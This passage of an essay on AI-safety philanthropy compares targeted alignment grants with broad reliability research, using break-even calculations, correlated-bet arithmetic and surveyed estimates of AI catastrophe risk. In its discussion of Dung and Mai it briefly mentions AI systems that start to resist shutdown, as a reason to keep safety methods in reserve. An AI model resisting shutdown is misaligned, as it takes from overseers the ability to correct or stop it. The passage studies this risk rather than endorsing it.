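Open Philanthropy had its own theory of diversification, which may or may not cover the grant to NSF. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), co-founder Karnofsky explained why the organisation spread its money over several worldviews, or sets of highly debatable beliefs that favour different kinds of giving. He agreed that a donor should be neutral about risk, since failing to do good is not like going bankrupt, but he favoured spreading money because of deep uncertainty and diminishing returns.

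Karnofsky guessed that in causes such as AI risk, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Spending the whole budget on the best produces 10 units, while spreading it evenly produces 14. But if the best worldview were 100 times as good as the others, concentrating would produce 200 units and spreading 109. Karnofsky accepted that spreading makes no sense for someone who is highly confident that one cause is far better, or for an individual giving $100,000 a year.

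Coefficient Giving's current explanation gives more weight to differences in values. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews, which respectively favour global health, preventing catastrophes, scientific progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. The organisation thinks there may be no common scale for comparing them, and admits that it has no precise formula for dividing the money. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares the arrangement to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree beforehand to split any winnings. Good Ventures planned to divide its money into buckets and treat each as a person with different values.

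These buckets are large. In 2018, Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least half of available capital for work on the long-term future. In July 2026 it committed $1 billion for the year to global health programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). That is about as much as it expects to commit this year to technical AI safety, security and training, although it calls the increase a one-off.

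This gives little support to letting catastrophic-risk funding drift into mainstream research. A donor who divides money between preventing catastrophes and treating malaria is deciding how much each bucket gets. Money in the catastrophic-risk bucket is meant to prevent catastrophes, so there is no reason to spend it on safer drones unless they help with that. If the donor wants the drones for their ordinary benefits, the grant belongs in another bucket and has to compete with the best grants there.

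Coefficient Giving estimates, using GiveWell's figures, that its earlier funding saved over 100,000 lives. The new $1 billion will nearly double that funding, so the earlier cost was very roughly $10,000 a life. At that price, $5 million would save about 500 people. A $5 million reliability project would have to do as much good to be the best hedge against the possibility that AI was never going to cause a catastrophe. Some might, if a whole industry adopted the results, but few can offer similar evidence in advance.

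### Projects that fail together

A hedge also fails if it depends on the same assumption as the main bet, and even a large portfolio can depend on very few assumptions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example from engineering, where designers often stack several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10%, the same as with a single protection, if they always fail in the same conditions.

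Research projects can share a weakness in the same way. Suppose 11 projects each have a 10% chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance that at least one helps is about 69%. Now suppose all 11 depend on one assumption, such as that engineers can write down precisely what "safe" means for the dangerous system. The assumption has a 20% chance of being true, in which case each project has a 50% chance of helping. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one helps falls to 20%. A twelfth project that depends on the same assumption adds almost nothing, while one that doesn't adds four percentage points even if its own chance of helping is only 5%.

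The numbers are invented, but the worry applies to NSF's programme. Its investigators came largely from neighbouring fields that work from mathematical specifications, and the call's requirement for a precise definition of safety would have strengthened the correlation between projects. The projects on cars, robots and power grids look varied because they involve different machines, but many rest on the same assumption.

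In both versions of the example, the expected number of helpful projects is 1.1, so a donor who gains equally from every success should not care whether successes are correlated. Correlation matters when one success would be enough, or when later successes add less. Anyone who defends broad funding as protection against an unexpected route probably has such a case in mind, because they fear having nothing that works.

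Generalists can reasonably reply that targeted techniques also tend to fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the failures are shared. For instance, a sudden jump in capabilities could defeat several techniques at once. They recommend often prioritizing a technique that fails under different conditions from the others, even over one that fails less frequently. They also see value in keeping methods in reserve in case AI systems start to resist shutdown. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, so it may make the targeted field look more uniform than it is.

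Outside disciplines and outside funders could both reduce the correlation. The review article *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* finds that many of the benefits in models of divided research come from differences among the researchers. The forum post *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* discusses Jack Lewars's warning that when one funder with one mindset controls most of the money, a single error can spread through the whole system. Open Philanthropy at least kept its own blind spots from determining the awards by letting NSF's panels, which had different ones, choose the projects.

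This reply supports recruiting people with varied backgrounds to work on catastrophic risk, as UK AISI did, but not adding more projects from the same few neighbouring fields.

### Telling a hedge from an accident

Almost any grant can look like a hedge afterwards, because it would have been useful in some imaginable world. A donor who chose to hedge should be able to show what share of the budget they set in advance and say what would make them raise or lower it. If broad work grows from 10% of the portfolio to 40% and nobody changes the estimates behind it, the increase was not a planned hedge.

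The donor should also be able to say which scenario a grant hedges against. "We might be wrong about AI" is too vague to rule out any grant. The possibility that the most dangerous systems will be autonomous machines instead of language models would favour some robotics projects over others, and evidence could make it more or less likely.

The bets in a hedge should be independent of the main bet and of each other. The donor can check this by writing down, for each project, the assumption that would ruin it if false, then counting how many projects share each assumption. If most of the hedge depends on a precise definition of safety, funding a second discipline that doesn't need one is worth more than funding ten more projects in the first.

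Open Philanthropy's grant to NSF does poorly on these tests. The $5 million was a fixed sum, so it could not grow unnoticed. But Open Philanthropy filed the grant under the risks of advanced AI, which makes it part of the main bet. The grant's stated purpose doesn't describe a world in which the main bet fails and the grant is still useful, and the awards were too alike to cover many such worlds. A donor who wanted a hedge could have asked NSF, before the call for proposals went out, to reserve part of the money for proposals that don't assume anyone can specify safety in advance.

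## What risk estimates make each position reasonable

A donor choosing between a targeted grant and a broad one often needs only a rough estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which the two grants are worth the same. A donor who thinks the true risk is well above it should choose the targeted grant, and doesn't need to settle whether the risk is 5% or 15%.

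### The break-even calculation

Suppose there is a probability P that AI causes a catastrophe that kills L people, and a targeted grant removes a fraction r of that risk. The grant saves P × r × L lives on average. A broad grant of the same size removes t times as much risk, where t is the transfer rate, and saves another b lives through ordinary benefits such as safer cars. The two grants are worth the same when:

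P × r × L = t × P × r × L + b

Solving for P gives:

break-even risk = b / ((1 − t) × r × L)

The inputs here are invented. Let b be 100 lives, L be 8 billion (roughly everyone alive), t be 20% and r be 1 in 100,000. If a catastrophe were otherwise certain, the targeted grant would save 80,000 lives on average, and the broad grant would save 16,000 plus the 100 ordinary lives. Those 100 lives make up for the gap of 64,000 only if the probability of catastrophe is at most 100/64,000, or about 0.16%.

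The table shows how this changes with r, t and the size of the catastrophe. "Never" means the answer exceeds 100%, so the broad grant is better no matter how likely the catastrophe is.

| r | t | Everyone dies | A tenth of people die | A million people die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 0.16% | 1.6% | Never |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20% | 1.6% | 16% | Never |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1.25% | 12.5% | Never |
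| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 12.5% | Never | Never |

Judging r is easier for a whole field than for one grant. If the grant is $5 million and every dollar is equally effective, an r of 1 in 100,000 implies that $10 billion of targeted research would remove 2% of the risk. Someone who thinks $10 billion would remove 20% should use an r ten times as large, which lowers the break-even risk to 0.016%.

The value of b is also open to dispute. GiveWell's figures imply that $5 million could save roughly 500 people. If a broad grant saved that many, its break-even risk would be 0.78% instead of 0.16%.

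The transfer rate has little effect on the break-even risk across the range estimated for NSF's first round. Raising the rate from about 4% to 22% raises the break-even risk only from 0.13% to 0.16%. The rate becomes decisive near 100%, where the broad grant provides its ordinary benefits with almost no loss of protection. Of the kinds of broad work considered earlier, only isolation and security had a range that reached 90%.

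Scaling each side by its additionality, A, gives:

break-even risk = A(broad) × b / ((A(targeted) − t × A(broad)) × r × L)

If 80% of the targeted work would not have happened without this funding, but companies would have done three quarters of the broad work anyway, the break-even risk falls from 0.16% to about 0.04%.

Matching money has the opposite effect, because it acts like additionality above 100%. In the best case for Open Philanthropy's NSF grant, it led to extra work worth four times its own value, so A(broad) is 4. Against a fully additional targeted grant, the break-even risk is then about 0.6% at a transfer rate of 4% and 4.2% at 22%. These figures are slightly too favourable to the NSF grant, since the research NSF gave up would have had ordinary benefits.

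### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The most widely cited estimates come from AI Impacts, which surveys people who publish at leading AI venues. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, without setting a deadline. In 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

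AI Impacts collected its most recent survey answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median risk estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and the group thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Wording can also change answers a great deal, a weakness of expert surveys that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) stresses. In the new survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date for even odds that every occupation would be automated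 was 2098.

Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the 2023 survey results and to a preoccupation with speculative futures that they said distracts from present harms. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four versions of the question got similar answers that year, with a median of 5% on three and 10% on the other. This is a good answer to the objection that the results depend on a single phrasing, but it doesn't show that machine learning experts are good at predicting extinction.

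A University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam took this as evidence that most researchers aren't preoccupied with it. As Portfolio points out, the two surveys don't contradict each other. Someone can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

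The Forecasting Research Institute surveys both professional forecasters and AI experts. Its 2022 existential-risk tournament produced an estimate near 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The institute's newer panel considered a broader kind of catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts' answers depend heavily on how fast AI improves. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while under rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

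IDM also describes a study in which two groups at MIT asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. The groups defined a catastrophe as any event with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. That definition is much easier to meet than the other two.

Individuals gave higher figures in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) add estimates from Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's estimate assumes no regulation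 or coordinated slowdown.

The table separates extinction from wider catastrophes.

| Who and when | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Extinction | This century | About 3% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | None | About 50% |
| Williams, September 2026 | Extinction | Three years | 70% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or lasting disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
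| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or lasting disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, slow progress | More than a tenth of people die | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.08%; 1%; 2% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, rapid progress | More than a tenth of people die | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 1%; 5%; 10% |
| MIT study, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, or large losses or social damage | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

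The personal estimates are weak evidence of what researchers in general believe. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Irving's comes from a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found people through its own contacts and admits the sample is unrepresentative. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave an estimate of at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Event audiences are also self-selected, and people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of about 50% before it began.

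Optimists who will name a figure are harder to find. Narayanan and Kapoor refuse on principle. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 mostly Nordic researchers and experts about the risk before 2050, three mathematicians at Chalmers University said 60–80%, others thought the risk low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to estimate it. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, calls 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but adds that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

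The AI Impacts question has also been put to 241 language models, which gave an estimate of about 10%. The models were trained on what people have written about the subject, so their estimate is hardly independent evidence.

### Setting the estimates beside the thresholds

If r is 1 in 100,000 and the transfer rate is 20%, the break-even risk is 0.16%, and all the extinction estimates in the table are far above it. If r is ten times smaller, the break-even risk rises to 1.6%, and all the estimates are still above it. A donor who accepts any of these estimates and thinks targeted work is even modestly effective should side with the critics of drift.

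At a break-even risk of 12.5%, which position is reasonable depends on whether a donor uses the median or the mean, because both AI Impacts medians fall below the threshold and both means fall above it. A donor who finds every respondent equally believable should use the mean, because the expected number of lives saved depends on it. But a minority of very worried researchers pulls the mean up, and a donor who thinks those researchers are mistaken has reason to stay closer to the median.

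These comparisons treat the AI Impacts outcome as if everyone died. People would survive some kinds of permanent disempowerment, so the donor has to decide how bad that would be compared with extinction.

The expert panel's catastrophe kills at least about 800 million people, so the thresholds are ten times higher. Under rapid progress, the panel's estimate of 5% by 2050 is above the 1.6% threshold. Under slow progress, its estimate stays below the threshold until some time after 2050. If r is 1 in a million, the threshold rises to 16%, and even the panel's estimate for 2100 under rapid progress is below it.

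The MIT figures sound the most alarming but give targeted work the least support. For a catastrophe that kills a million people, the broad grant in the example is the better choice at any probability. A fact-checker for a fundraising appeal should check that it doesn't multiply the high probability of a small catastrophe by the stakes of a large one, which is easy to do.

Smaller disasters don't much strengthen the case for broad grants either. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. At the minimum of 50 deaths, even a grant that removed 1% of that risk would save about 0.3 lives in expectation. If broad work saves 100 lives, it will probably do so by preventing everyday harms such as road accidents and misdiagnoses.

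P should include only the risk that the grant can still reduce. Williams's three-year deadline would leave little time for research that begins next autumn, so his 70% estimate is a weaker reason to fund a long project than it looks.

### Why the probability does not settle the dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. A reader who accepts this might put P at 90% and also think that no technical grant would help in time. If r is one in a billion, a targeted grant saves about seven lives on average, while the broad grant saves about 101, nearly all through ordinary benefits. This reader should prefer funding research on safer cars to funding research on alignment, but would probably rather fund a campaign to stop companies from building superhuman AI.

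Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction can still have reason to fund targeted work. If they put the risk at 0.5%, a sixth of the tournament's figure, and keep the other inputs from the worked example, the targeted grant saves 400 lives on average and the broad grant saves 180.

Larger stakes lower the break-even risk, as a larger r does. If L includes people who would otherwise be born later, and there are 100 of them for each person alive today, the break-even risk drops to about 0.0016%. An optimist would then have to be extraordinarily confident that the risk is low to prefer the broad grant.

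So two people who agree about P can disagree about the grant because they disagree about r. Far less attention has gone to r: thousands of researchers have answered surveys about the probability of catastrophe, but no comparable survey covers what fraction of the risk a $5 million grant would remove.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumed that AI will be developed and asked how much of its income a society should give up to make it safer. To answer this, he had to assume how effective the spending would be. He started from Covid-19. The United States lost about 4% of GDP in response to the disease, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than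 a year's GDP per head.

In his model, people choose between consuming now and spending to reduce a single risk of extinction at the end of a period. If N people each spend x, the risk is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends money to reduce it, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how well the spending works. His baseline is a 1% risk over ten years, half of it removable. He assumes spending a full year of GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. He puts no weight on future generations.

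With these inputs, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. Halving the risk lowers it to 8.3%, and counting one future generation the size of today's population raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk between 0% and 2% along with the other main inputs. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

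Jones derives an approximate condition for spending nothing:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

ξ is the fraction of removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the length of the period in years, and WTP is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At the baseline, this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1%, it would be 0.3 and the best level would be zero.

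The totals are hard to reconcile, though. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, yet Jones values removing all the removable risk at only 0.6 of a year. The model appears to count the protection from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Without T, the condition gives 0.3 at the baseline, and the best level of spending would be zero. A risk of 10%, the latest AI Impacts median, would still justify spending. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

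Jones's baseline also implies a much smaller r than the worked example. American GDP is roughly $29 trillion, and on his curve the first $5 million would remove about one part in 17 million of the risk. With b at 100 and a transfer rate of 20%, the break-even risk is then about 26%, higher than all the AI Impacts medians and means above. But Jones chose his curve for spending on the scale of a national economy, and the first few billion dollars in a small field may reduce risk by much more than it implies.

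The model has a single spending variable, so it can't show whether the money should go to targeted or broad work. Someone could agree with spending 1% of GDP and still fund only the wrong research.

### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

Even if P is 10%, the targeted grant in the worked example has only about a one in a million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Many people distrust multiplying such a small chance by 8 billion lives and concluding that the grant saves 8,000 of them.

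In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a reward. You don't believe him, but if you decide by multiplying the reward by the chance that he'll pay it, he can always name a reward large enough to make the trade look good. A donor who counts trillions of future people risks the same problem, because with stakes that large, hardly any evidence of safety could change the donor's mind.

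In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reply that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on those future people. They accept that a prominent argument from longtermism, the view that gives great weight to the far future, goes too far because it implies that people should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation. But they argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. The worked example also counts only people alive today.

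That deals with an enormous L but not a tiny r. A defender of targeted work can point out that nobody funds only one grant. A thousand grants like the example would remove 1% of the risk, and if P is 10%, they would have a one in a thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe. Societies insure against less likely events. A single vote or vaccination also has a tiny chance of mattering, but few people think elections and vaccination programmes are pointless.

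A donor could instead ignore any chance below some threshold, such as 1 in 100,000. But the decision would then depend on how the grants were grouped, because the donor would refuse each of the thousand grants separately but accept all of them as a single programme.

The more damaging objection is that nobody can estimate r well enough to use it. Suppose a donor thinks r is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million, 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100 million. The average is about 1 in 360,000, which gives a break-even risk of 0.56%. Nearly all of that average comes from the most optimistic guess, and if the donor drops it, the break-even risk rises to about 4.2%, between the tournament's 3% and the older AI Impacts median of 5%. The decision can therefore depend on whether it is reasonable to include that one guess.

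The grant might also do harm, for instance by making AI more capable. One reader of the 2020 forum post feared that mainstream research would do this. If a targeted grant has a 40% chance of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, the effective r is only a fifth of the hoped-for value. Estimates for broad work need the same adjustment, and researchers doing that work have even less reason to check for such effects.

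This objection is a good reason to use a low r, and to prefer grants whose effect on the risk someone can explain. It also applies to some broad work. A generalist who hopes that a study of drones will help with some unforeseen catastrophe is also multiplying huge stakes by a small chance, usually smaller than the targeted researcher's. Only the ordinary benefits avoid the problem, because people can measure how many accidents the work prevents. The Pascal's mugging objection is therefore weakest against an optimist who supports broad work for those benefits.

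### Which combinations support which position

Both r and t depend on how soon dangerous systems arrive. If they arrive within two years, most research will finish too late, so r falls. The transfer rate, t, probably falls too, because researchers have to adapt methods built for small models or robots before they can help with large models. If dangerous systems are 20 years away, both r and t could rise.

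The table keeps b at 100 and L at 8 billion. The value of r already allows for research that arrives too late. All the combinations are invented.

| P | r | t | Time available | Break-even risk | Position supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 10 years | 0.16% | Critics of drift: targeted work, by a wide margin |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | 2 years | 1.3% | Critics of drift, but only for projects that finish quickly |
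| 0.5% | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 30 years | 0.16% | An optimist who still funds targeted work |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 30 years | 0.16% | Optimists: broad work, for its ordinary benefits |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20% | 10 years | 1.6% | Broad work, narrowly |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 20 years | 12.5% | Generalists: broad work that transfers almost fully |
| 50% | 1 in 100,000,000 | 5% | 2 years | Over 100% | A pessimist about research: broad beats targeted, and policy may beat both |
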